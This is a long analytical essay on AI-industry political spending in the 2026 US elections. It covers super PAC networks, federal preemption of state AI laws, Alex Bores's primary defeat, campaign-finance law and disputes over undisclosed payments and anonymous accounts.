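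Companies also have some protection without a new federal law. Courts can strike down a state law if the burden it puts on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test known as *Pike* balancing. Perault expects some state AI laws to fail it. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, which makes them a poor remedy, especially for start-ups.

McCune compares AI with finance, where he says it would be strange to let California set the standards for everyone. But his opponents can use the comparison too. Finance has national rules because Congress created strong federal regulators, several of which McCune mentions, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. Yet in the same conversation, he argues against a new federal agency whose approval AI models would need before release.

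#### China

McCune firmly believes that without a federal standard "we will lose this AI race to China". Perault says this could happen if American developers spend their resources on state rules, because their products would improve more slowly and users would turn to foreign ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same argument in testimony for a hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*. He compared a patchwork of state laws to "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race.

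The first step is the weak one, because none of the three shows that state laws have noticeably slowed American development, or by how much. Perault's evidence is the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost model alarmed American developers in January 2025. But neither California nor New York had passed its law on the most advanced models by then, so those laws cannot have helped DeepSeek catch up. DeepSeek's success does show that Chinese competition is serious, which is a reason to look carefully at the burden of any rule, whether from a state or Congress.

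The network has also used the China argument to win over the public. According to Wired's May 2026 investigation, its nonprofit, Build American AI, paid TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 a video for scripted messages calling Chinese AI a national security threat. The argument may still be true, but paying for scripted messages is very different from O'Farrell's idea of earning the public's trust.

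### Which rules the backers would accept

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told The Hill that the group wanted a "pro-growth, pro-innovation AI policy", preferably through a national framework (reposted by Spiegelstuff, 2026). Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach when he launched a $10 million campaign for one (CNBC, reposted by Newsio as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025).

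Andreessen Horowitz goes into much more detail. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from late 2025, makes nine proposals to Congress. They would regulate the use of AI and leave its development mostly alone. For example, prosecutors would treat fraud committed with an AI system as fraud, but the law would not dictate how the developer builds the system. The table combines the written proposals with what Perault and McCune said in the podcast.

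| Rule | The firm's position |
|---|---|
| Existing fraud, civil rights and consumer laws apply to AI | For |
| Children under 13 need a parent's consent, and teenagers get extra protections | For |
| Nobody under 18 may use AI tools | Against |
| Developers publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses | For, with less powerful models exempt |
| Developers publish safety frameworks, as under California's SB 53 | Against |
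| A federal office tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological attacks | Open to it |
| Developers must pass a government test before releasing a model | Against |
| States regulate harmful uses of AI | For |
| States regulate how companies develop models | Against |

Some of these proposals would require companies to give parents ways to limit how their children use AI, tell young users that they are not talking to a human, and have a plan for when a user mentions suicide. The firm also wants public money for research, retraining workers, and computing power that small companies can use. O'Farrell suggests some similar measures in his essay, but he wants the industry to pay for them.

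The firm's best argument against stricter rules is that licensing would favor large companies. Perault uses the word for any system in which a developer needs a certain score on an official test before releasing a model. He argues that large companies would help write the test and would make it suit them. He has the same worry about voluntary schemes that protect certified companies from lawsuits, since a start-up that couldn't afford certification would be at a disadvantage. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen made a version of this argument that year, when he said that bad-faith companies were exploiting sincere calls for regulation to gain an advantage.

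This is a serious problem, and even well-intentioned rules can have it. Perault also suggests an alternative, in which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could offer several tests that small companies could afford to run, and customers could compare the results. But this would give up the power to stop a dangerous release, which is the main reason people propose a required test.

The firm is least convincing on the most serious risks. It writes that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because AI helps both attackers and defenders, but AI may not help them equally. In the same passage, the firm warns that AI could let many more people attack critical infrastructure, which only the most sophisticated groups can do today. The threat of punishment for harmful use also does little good if the attacker is out of reach, or if the harm is an accident too large for anyone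 to compensate.

The backers can fairly say that they have a policy. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes a similar set of recommendations from the Trump administration, covering seven areas, including child protection and jobs as well as preemption. Negotiators for both sides would have to settle how much of this policy the backers would insist on before overriding the states. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network backed preemption "without an equivalent federal standard".

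McCune's comments give that charge some support. He said in the podcast that the moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025, "ultimately was the right thing to do", although it would have given companies only temporary relief. Perault added that states could still have enforced general laws, such as those against fraud, and that the firm would have left them more room than the moratorium did. Still, McCune was willing to accept limits on the states first and wait for the federal rules.

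### How far Leading the Future is from Public First

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (July 2026) reports that the two networks are closer than the labels "pro" and "anti" regulation suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

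As evidence, Vlasto said that his network supports the RAISE Act. The network accepted the law after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York's legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties. CNBC reported that the network still opposed Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stricter version. On this account, the network punished Bores for the kind of law he wanted, whereas O'Farrell describes it as punishing him simply for taking up AI regulation.

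But Vlasto's support for the act doesn't fit well with the early ad in which the network complained of a "chaotic patchwork" and said the act "hands AI to state regulators". Both complaints also apply to the weaker final version, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents. His support also doesn't fit with the views of the network's largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz. Perault said the firm would "strongly oppose" a federal bill with safety frameworks like California's, and the final New York act resembles California's law. The network may be more moderate than the firm, or it may have accepted a law that it could no longer prevent. It also gives up little by supporting the act while it campaigns for a federal law that could override it.

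Two large disagreements with Public First remain. The first is over what the states may do until Congress acts. Public First has fought attempts to stop states from acting, while Leading the Future's allies wanted to limit them before a federal law was ready. The second is over what a federal law should require from the developers of the most powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz would accept basic disclosures and some government testing, but no conditions on release.

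The effect of preemption on child protection would depend on the wording of the bill. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and 13 other groups urged Democrats whom Leading the Future had endorsed to reject its support. They argued in the project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) that preemption would ban state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products. Andreessen Horowitz's written proposals would let states keep enforcing laws on children's safety. McCune, however, complained in the podcast that some legislators were using children's bills as a "shell" for broader bans on AI. A preemption law would have to distinguish child protection laws from rules on AI development, and the two sides would probably draw that line differently.

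## Two other answers: spend on the other side, or change the law

O'Farrell wants the AI industry's donors to voluntarily stop spending on elections. Many people who share his dislike of Leading the Future doubt that appealing to donors will achieve much. Some fund the other side, so that legislators who want to regulate AI also have rich allies. Others want to change the law that lets anyone spend such sums.

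### The case for answering money with money

A legislator has good reason to drop an AI safety bill, even if her voters would like it, when she fears an $8.2 million campaign like the one against Alex Bores and expects nobody to pay for her defence. She has less to fear if she has an ally with money. The people who fund that ally may well wish that neither side spent anything, but if they alone stopped, legislators would face the other side's threat without that support.

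Public First makes this promise openly. On June 30, 2026, a week after Bores lost his primary, its nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Brad Carson, one of its founders, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." The organisers credited the surge to anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, says in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that he gave $500,000 to counteract as much of the industry's political money as he could.

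Besides protecting its allies, Public First was asking candidates in February where they stood on AI and trying to make it a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Carson said in June that the political risk now lay in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards". A politician who opposes AI rules could take that as a warning, much as O'Farrell thinks legislators took the ads against Bores. So far Public First has attacked few candidates. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts its spending at $23.3 million across 14 races, about 4% of it against candidates. For Leading the Future, the share was 22%, all of it against Bores.

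Public First's donors could agree with O'Farrell that big money distorts elections whoever pays, and still give, because without their money the distortion would remain and favour Leading the Future. His objection is strongest if the industry's campaign fails on its own, as he forecasts, since money spent to counter it would then be wasted. But if the campaign does frighten legislators, somebody has to make regulating AI feel safer to them, and his essay doesn't explain who would do that before the next election.

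O'Farrell's argument about where the contest leads is stronger. Each side's announcements help the other raise money, as Public First's ten-day surge shows. He wants legislators who are "independent enough" to write good law, but one who survives an $8 million attack because another group spent even more is not obviously independent, since she may now be indebted to the donors who defended her instead of afraid of those who attacked her.

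### Anthropic's gifts and their limits

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained it didn't "want to sit on the sidelines" while governments made decisions that would affect nearly every part of public life. It said few organised groups were working for AI safeguards, while vast resources had gone to groups that opposed them. It also cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

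In July the company gave another $20 million, and Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The February announcement had mentioned public education but no such limit, and many readers took the first gift for campaign money. Bloomberg's headline on the day of that announcement was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*. But Transformer had reported before the June primaries that the first gift came with a ban on using it to influence federal elections, so the restriction was not new in July.

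Because of this limit, O'Farrell was less wrong than he seemed when he named Anthropic's executives, rather than the company, as Public First's backers. If Public First Action respected the limit, donors other than Anthropic paid for its network's ads supporting Bores, and some of them may have been Anthropic executives. Outsiders can't check because the nonprofit does not name its donors. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs by then came from anonymous donors other than Anthropic.

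Despite the limit, Anthropic's $40 million can increase election spending even if none of it pays for candidates' ads. If Anthropic covers the policy staff, polls and educational campaigns, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Still, O'Farrell would find the restricted gifts hard to condemn, since the publicity campaign he may help fund would also be a kind of public education during an election year. His objection plainly applies, however, to the donations that Anthropic's leaders and staff made themselves. Dario Amodei gave $1 million on May 4 to a super PAC, not to the nonprofit. Citation Needed lists five other employees who gave the network's super PACs $2.2 million, nearly half of it from one researcher, Peter Lofgren.

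Voters in Bores's district could not have known about Amodei's gift when they voted on June 23. The press reported it only in mid-July, after the super PAC filed its quarterly accounts, in articles such as *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Public First's secrecy is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more open. Transformer points out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first policy issue, and that Leading the Future's super PACs, by contrast, name all their donors. Leading the Future does have a nonprofit with secret donors, Build American AI, but hadn't used it to fund super PACs. Cohen told Transformer that Public First's arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right that it's standard in Washington, but O'Farrell and many voters object to how Washington operates.

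### The Guardrails Alliance and OpenAI's employees

The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also wants stronger AI rules, tries to avoid depending on an AI company. Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it on June 18, 2026, with money from tech workers, unions and parents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the super PAC had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections.

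Guardrails' official accounts showed only $741,778 received by June 30, much less than the group had announced, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Small groups have the same reason as large ones to announce the biggest number they can, and pledges may explain the difference, as they probably explain much of Leading the Future's larger gap.

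Seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails more than $215,000, although their company's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He told WIRED that he had spent four years working on ways to limit the harm AI might do to society, and had come to fear this work would be wasted without rules to hold companies accountable. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, one of the super PACs supporting Bores, and $28,000 directly to candidates.

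Although these are large sums for employees, the seven together gave Guardrails less than 1% of the $25 million that Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future. OpenAI itself takes neither side. It writes in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate speak for themselves.

The employees' gifts matter more as evidence because people who own shares in an AI company stand to lose money if strict rules slow it down. They therefore have less to gain than Anthropic does from rules that might hurt OpenAI. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the OpenAI employees who donated the most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, siding with their main competitor's staff. These donations make it harder to explain the whole campaign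 for AI rules as Anthropic's business strategy, though seven donors, or even a few dozen, are too few to represent a workforce of thousands.

Guardrails turned from defence to attack in October, when it announced $1.2 million in advertising against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. O'Farrell had warned that such candidates might look captured. Because Guardrails was paying to make them look that way, any harm to them would be poor evidence that voters turn against AI money without prompting.

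### Whether Anthropic is buying rules that suit it

Critics of Public First suspect that Anthropic, like its opponents, is trying to buy favourable rules. Campaign Legal Center includes the company in what it calls "Big AI", a very small group of donors with a clear interest in how governments regulate them. CNBC wrote in July that AI companies were preparing to shape the first national law on AI through their super PACs.

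In its February statement, Anthropic replied that good policy would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It added that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that small companies would have no reason to fear them. By July it also wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that broke the rules and, as a last resort, block a model that might cause a catastrophe.

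These rules would bind Anthropic, but they could also favour it over newcomers. The exemption for less powerful models would not protect a start-up that hoped to rival Claude. Andreessen Horowitz similarly says that licensing would favour large companies.

Anthropic's self-interest is easiest to see in the foreign policy it supports. It wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips abroad and action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Both would hold back the Chinese companies that compete with it. These measures also have serious security arguments behind them, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show that they are bad policy.

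Nobody can tell from press releases whether Anthropic's proposals, or Andreessen's concern for start-ups, come from conviction or commercial interest. The charge is a good reason for legislators to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, but a weaker reason to prefer the other side's, because Leading the Future's donors also stand to gain from the rules they want.

### What Citizens United decided

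Campaign finance reformers think the law is a bigger problem than which donors win. Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's richest members dominate the discussion of how to regulate it, they drown out everyone else. It blames a legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend unlimited money on elections. On this view, the spending by both Leading the Future and Public First is a result of that framework.

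The best-known part of that framework is *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton to cable television viewers during the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law then barred unions and corporations, including nonprofits, from using their own funds for such broadcasts shortly before an election or for independent expenditures at any time. The Supreme Court struck down both bans 5–4 in January 2010.

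The majority reasoned that the government may limit political money to prevent corruption, by which it meant favours exchanged for money. It argued that a group that spends without consulting the candidate has made no such exchange, so the government has no good enough reason to stop the spending. The Court left in place the ban on corporations giving directly to candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the rules that make groups disclose who pays for political ads.

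Two months after the ruling, a federal appeals court made super PACs possible by extending the same reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. It decided that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. Until then, nobody could give such a group more than $5,000 a year. Without that cap, Andreessen could give Leading the Future $12.5 million in a day.

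Individuals had an even older right to spend any amount on their own independent ads, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Brockman could therefore have bought ads against a candidate in 2009 if he had paid for them himself. Super PACs made it much easier for several donors to combine their money and hire professionals to spend it.

Under the Court's reasoning, the intimidation O'Farrell alleges hardly counts as corruption. A legislator who quietly drops a bill has received nothing from anyone, and the group may never have mentioned her name. Reformers still regard such intimidation as one of the main ways that money influences law.

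### What each reform would change

Campaign Legal Center proposes better disclosure, stricter rules on independence, and an end to unlimited spending. These reforms would affect the AI groups very differently.

Disclosure would be the easiest change to defend in court, because the justices have already accepted it. Congress could, for example, require a nonprofit that funds a super PAC to name the donors behind the money. This would have revealed little about Leading the Future's super PACs, whose main donors are well known, but it would have forced Public First Action to identify some of its own. Undisclosed money is also a problem outside AI. After the midterms, the New York Times reported that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier, as quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026).

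Congress could also close the gap between when a super PAC spends money and when it has to name its donors. Some groups exploit this gap. Lead Left spent more than $2.4 million on Democratic primaries and timed its reports so that voters would learn who paid only after the primaries, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Faster reporting would have revealed Amodei's gift before New York voted.

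Stricter rules on independence would target super PACs that work too closely with politicians. The law treats spending planned with a candidate as a gift to that candidate, so the ordinary limits apply. But the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has made exceptions. Campaign Legal Center (2026) sued the agency in May over an opinion that lets campaigns and outside groups plan door-to-door canvassing together. Federal officeholders may not control a super PAC. In a September complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) quoted Trump saying of MAGA Inc., his super PAC, "This is my money that I control."

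These rules would probably matter more for the $12 million that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave MAGA Inc. than for their gifts to Leading the Future, because a super PAC can frighten candidates without talking to any of them. Stricter enforcement might even have caused more trouble for Bores's side, since Transformer reports that a watchdog group worried about close ties between his campaign and Dream NYC.

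Only limits on the money itself would address the threat that worries O'Farrell. They would also remove the dilemma facing Public First's donors, because both sides would be limited at once. But overturning *Citizens United* alone would not be enough. That ruling protects spending by corporations, so reversing it would mainly restrain companies such as Meta. The courts would also have to overturn *SpeechNow* to stop four rich people from bankrolling Leading the Future, and *Buckley* to stop them from buying the ads themselves.

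This would take either a very different Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Opponents would argue that an amendment would let the government decide how much political speech is too much, and that incumbents would write the limits to protect themselves. Campaign Legal Center argues that the present framework undermines the First Amendment because the voices of a few rich people drown out the rest. Both arguments have force, but 38 states are unlikely to approve an amendment soon.

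Even an amendment would leave other ways to influence law. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbyists' activity on AI had grown 265% in three years. Software and services companies alone had 1,448 lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Companies that could no longer threaten legislators at election time would presumably spend more to persuade them between elections. O'Farrell might welcome some of that, since he wants the industry to engage with politicians, but lobbyists are also paid to protect their clients.

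### The Delaware payments

Existing rules can also fail when nobody enforces them. Leading the Future's two main spending committees, Think Big and American Mission, reported paying nearly all their money to two companies the public knows almost nothing about. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025, a few weeks before the committees began buying ads. Both gave mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

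The table combines figures from Campaign Legal Center's May complaint with later ones from The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

| Super PAC | Company it paid | Share of its spending (May complaint) | Total paid by late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants | 96.8% | $21.3 million |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group | 94.4% | $17.4 million |

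The Intercept described the total as more than $30 million, and the two amounts add up to $38.7 million.

Voters can learn very little about the ads from the official records. In one entry, Think Big (2026) reported paying Lantern $257,785.23 for digital work in June and gave an address in Sparks, Nevada. The entry identifies the super PAC and the company, but not who wrote the ad, filmed it or chose its audience.

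Committees may hire a general contractor that pays other firms, and they don't normally have to list those firms. But they aren't allowed to use a company that exists only on paper to hide whom they are paying. On May 5, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission had done this. The group doubts that two brand-new companies could have provided everything from advertising production to consulting.

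The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Leading the Future told Wired that its methods were legal. Investigators would need the companies' contracts and bank records to settle the matter, and outsiders cannot demand those.

Campaign Legal Center suggests two innocent-sounding motives for secrecy. Consultants may not want the public to know that they work against AI regulation, because opposing it is unpopular. They may also fear losing business, because politicians press them to work for only one party and Leading the Future supports both. Neither motive would excuse breaking the reporting rules.

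The payments conceal much less than a dark money group does, since everyone knows who funded the two committees. But the names of the firms could still matter, because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC may pass plans from one to the other. The FEC's rules treat a shared vendor as one possible sign of illegal coordination, and nobody can look for shared vendors if their names are secret. No evidence has emerged that Leading the Future coordinated with a candidate in this way.

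The kind of accusation Campaign Legal Center has made against Leading the Future's committees is not new or specific to AI. The group earlier alleged that Trump's committees had hidden more than $750 million of their 2020 spending behind two firms tied to his campaign, and it took that dispute to federal court (Campaign Legal Center, 2022).

The FEC has not ruled on the May complaint. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and has had fewer since spring 2025, so it could not rule at any point during the election. By December 2026, two commissioners remained, both Democrats, and more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting. About a third of those cases were approaching the five-year deadline for seeking penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

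Greenwood reported on December 7 that the Senate was expected to confirm two Republican commissioners that evening, which would bring the FEC back to four members. But the law also requires four votes to open an investigation, so all four commissioners, two from each party, would have to agree to investigate Lantern and Summit Ridge.

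## Did the spending frighten legislators away from AI rules?

O'Farrell's main example of intimidation is the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026, in New York's 12th congressional district. The district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and has the highest income per person in the country. Its long-serving congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and Democrats win the seat easily, so the primary would in effect choose his successor.

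Alex Bores entered the race for Congress in October 2025. New York's legislature had passed his RAISE Act that June, two months before Leading the Future launched, so the network was too late to stop him from sponsoring the bill. It could still keep him from winning the seat, or show other legislators that sponsoring such a bill might hurt their careers.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

The best evidence that the network meant to send a warning is that Bores's main opponent supported AI rules too. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman and the favourite to win, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios noted after the vote. Defeating Bores would therefore probably send another supporter of AI rules to Congress. If Leading the Future only wanted a friendlier representative, $8.2 million was a lot to spend on that result.

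Observers with different views of the industry saw the spending as a message. Molly White told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law in the next few years, and that the super PACs were largely addressing other candidates. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a similar view from Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. He thought the network was telling politicians that they would become targets if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First was telling them they could count on its support.

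The network may have had a more innocent reason to oppose Bores but not Lasher. Bores had pushed for the stricter version of the act, and as a former engineer who had made AI his subject, he might have led on AI in Congress, while Lasher would only have voted. A group that fears a law has good reason to keep the law's most capable advocate out of office. Even so, the network attacked one sponsor of the act and left another alone, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that it is safe to support AI rules as long as somebody else leads.

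Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). He told NOTUS that $100 million was in some sense "just a [venture capital] investment" for the donors, since their returns could run to trillions. Presenting himself as the victim of billionaires helped Bores, but he was right about the incentive, because donors who expect light regulation to be worth billions can afford to lose a lot of races.

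### What the ads said

One early ad argued about AI policy. The January ad was about Palantir's immigration enforcement contracts, and the dispute over it is about Bores's part in that work. His campaign denied the ad's claims, and he says he left Palantir in 2019 because of the contracts.

The donors probably didn't object to such work, since they included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's company, and the largest had also given heavily to Trump's super PAC. The attack suited Democratic voters in Manhattan but didn't help them judge the RAISE Act. Other legislators, however, knew who was paying for it and why.

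Bores's allies were more willing to talk about AI. *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* (Birnbaum and Allison, 2026) quotes ads from Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, that blamed AI for noisy data centres that drain the water supply and for the loss of millions of jobs. The Verge Today reports that Bores hadn't planned to make AI safety the centre of his campaign, and blames the feuding super PACs for pushing the AI safety label onto him. Birnbaum and Allison found that ads from AI-funded groups outside New York mostly avoided talking about AI.

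### What each side spent

Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Public First's Democratic arm spent its first $450,000 for him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In this race, at least, that order contradicts a Leading the Future spokesperson, who told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war.

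Bores's side later spent far more. Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars, mainly because they cover different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, counts only the two rival networks. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) covers the same two but gives a higher figure for Public First. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* includes other super PACs that supported him, and the updated NPR report carried by WYSU adds more tech money. Amounts marked with an asterisk below are sums or differences of published figures. Where a source doesn't state the spending against Bores, the calculation uses Think Big's final $8.2 million.

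| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $13.1 million* | $8.2 million | $21.3 million |
| Stan | about $15 million | $8.1 million | about $23 million* |
| AInauten | $19.3 million | $8.2 million | $27.4 million |
| WYSU | about $21 million* | $8.2 million | more than $29 million |

The sources agree closely on the spending against Bores, because one super PAC did nearly all of it. They also agree that his supporters spent more. Sledge's and Stan's figures for Public First differ by nearly $2 million. That is close to the $1.9 million that Larsen's group had spent by early June, so Stan's figure may include that group's spending. But Birnbaum and Allison also report more than $15 million for Public First's Democratic arm and mention Larsen's group separately, which counts against this explanation.

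Sledge's $21.3 million is also easy to confuse with the $21 million that Leading the Future said Anthropic's allies had spent. Sledge's figure covers two opposing networks, while the $21 million covers five super PACs on the same side.

### Why Lasher won

Lasher received 39.1% of the vote and Bores 35%. The gap was about 5,000 votes, according to The Information, so roughly 120,000 people voted. The $8 million of advertising could plausibly have persuaded 2,500 of them, about 2%, to choose Lasher over Bores, which would have been enough to decide the race.

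Lasher might well have won even if Leading the Future had never existed. He had once worked for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, who contributed $10 million to support him, more than Think Big spent on the race. Lasher was also a longtime political operative and the favourite before the vote, and Governor Kathy Hochul joined him at his election-night party.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, argues the opposite. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning a seat. NPR also thought the ads and mailers had mainly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field.

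The attack brought Bores attention and wealthy backers, but little-known candidates normally gain support during a campaign, and he had at least $13 million of outside help. His rise suggests that an attack can backfire when it brings in even more money for the other side, but it doesn't show that an attack backfires on its own. A legislator in a less famous race can't count on that money.

The industry money supporting Bores may have hurt him too. In a televised debate, rivals questioned him about this backing and said his proposals would favour tech firms, according to Particle's *AI Money Floods NY‑12 Primary*. Lasher told the "two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would take his cues from neither. Voters who disliked AI money could choose Lasher, who seemed free of it, though he had $10 million from a different billionaire.

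Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, whom he had beaten. Voters could therefore reject Bores without rejecting AI regulation, so the result is almost no evidence of whether they wanted regulation. Leading the Future may have caused Bores's defeat, but it didn't gain a vote in Congress for its policies.

The network said surprisingly little about the defeat. When Sherrod Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake publicly took credit, which made its next threat more believable. Josh Vlasto told Axios only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who want a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. It may equally have decided that claiming credit would offend voters, but either way it passed up a chance to make its threats more believable.

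When he conceded, Bores said the example set that night was "very much not the one they intended". Brad Carson of Public First called the result a "tactical defeat" for his side. Although Bores had lost, both men wanted other politicians to see the race as proof that a politician can survive an attack.

### The anonymous accounts

Leading the Future's best answer to O'Farrell is that it was also openly arguing for its policy through its nonprofit, Build American AI. That answer was weakened in June 2026, when Taylor Lorenz, a journalist, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected the nonprofit to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One was called "Doomers are dumb", after a mocking word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people.

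The "John Doomer" account made critics of AI look unhinged. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, the account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and called AI's supporters "organic drone[s]". It boasted of mailing dryer lint to tech companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. One post answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". That post appeared two weeks before an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

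Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI then admitted that an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts. This was at least the second time that spring the operation had blamed a contractor. When Johnston found that another contractor was using a platform of AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics, Leading the Future said it hadn't known and had ended the relationship.

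No published evidence shows that the network's leaders ordered the posts, but they may have helped spread them. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that almost the only people spreading the material were Leading the Future affiliates, including Vlasto, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Jason Kwon. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the network, and the title of its piece goes a little too far, because the posts that Obsolete describes hint at violence without plainly calling for it.

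Build American AI's grassroots support was also less spontaneous than it looked. The nonprofit has promoted its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to gather them, or about a dollar each. Buying ads to find supporters is common, and those people did sign up. Inventing an opponent is much worse, because it misleads the public about what the other side believes. Bores's allies may not have been entirely open either, since The Verge Today notes that Politico linked pro-Bores social media accounts to Larsen's super PAC.

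The "John Doomer" account seriously undermines the claim that the network simply argued for its policy in public. It is weaker evidence of intimidation, because it was aimed at the public and apparently meant to ridicule. The Tech Oversight Project says the anonymous accounts also attacked lawmakers personally. If so, that would give legislators another reason not to sponsor an AI bill.

### How unspent money can change a vote

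Economists have long wondered why there is so little money in American politics, given what it supposedly buys. A standard example is the sugar industry, which gave $2.8 million in the two-year 1998 election cycle, when federal protection was worth about $1 billion to it. Contributions may be small because they buy little influence. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, describes a view like this, in which a single gift is not very firmly linked to a candidate's prospects or a legislator's decisions.

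Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, offer a different answer. They assume that an interest group can make its gifts depend on what both candidates in a race promise. A candidate would then want to please the group both to receive its money and to keep that money from going to her opponent.

Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and would give her opponent $10,000 if she refused to help. She behaves as if the group had offered her $12,000. The weaker candidate will also help, roughly as much as $8,000 would have bought, because the group could still give the stronger candidate another $8,000. Public records would show only the $2,000 contribution.

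The group spends nothing on the threat as long as everyone gives in, so it can use the same reserve to threaten many people at once. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that 11 sugar committees, each able to give $10,000 against any House winner who opposed them, could threaten all 435 winners with a combined $48 million, 40 times what the industry's committees actually gave in House races.

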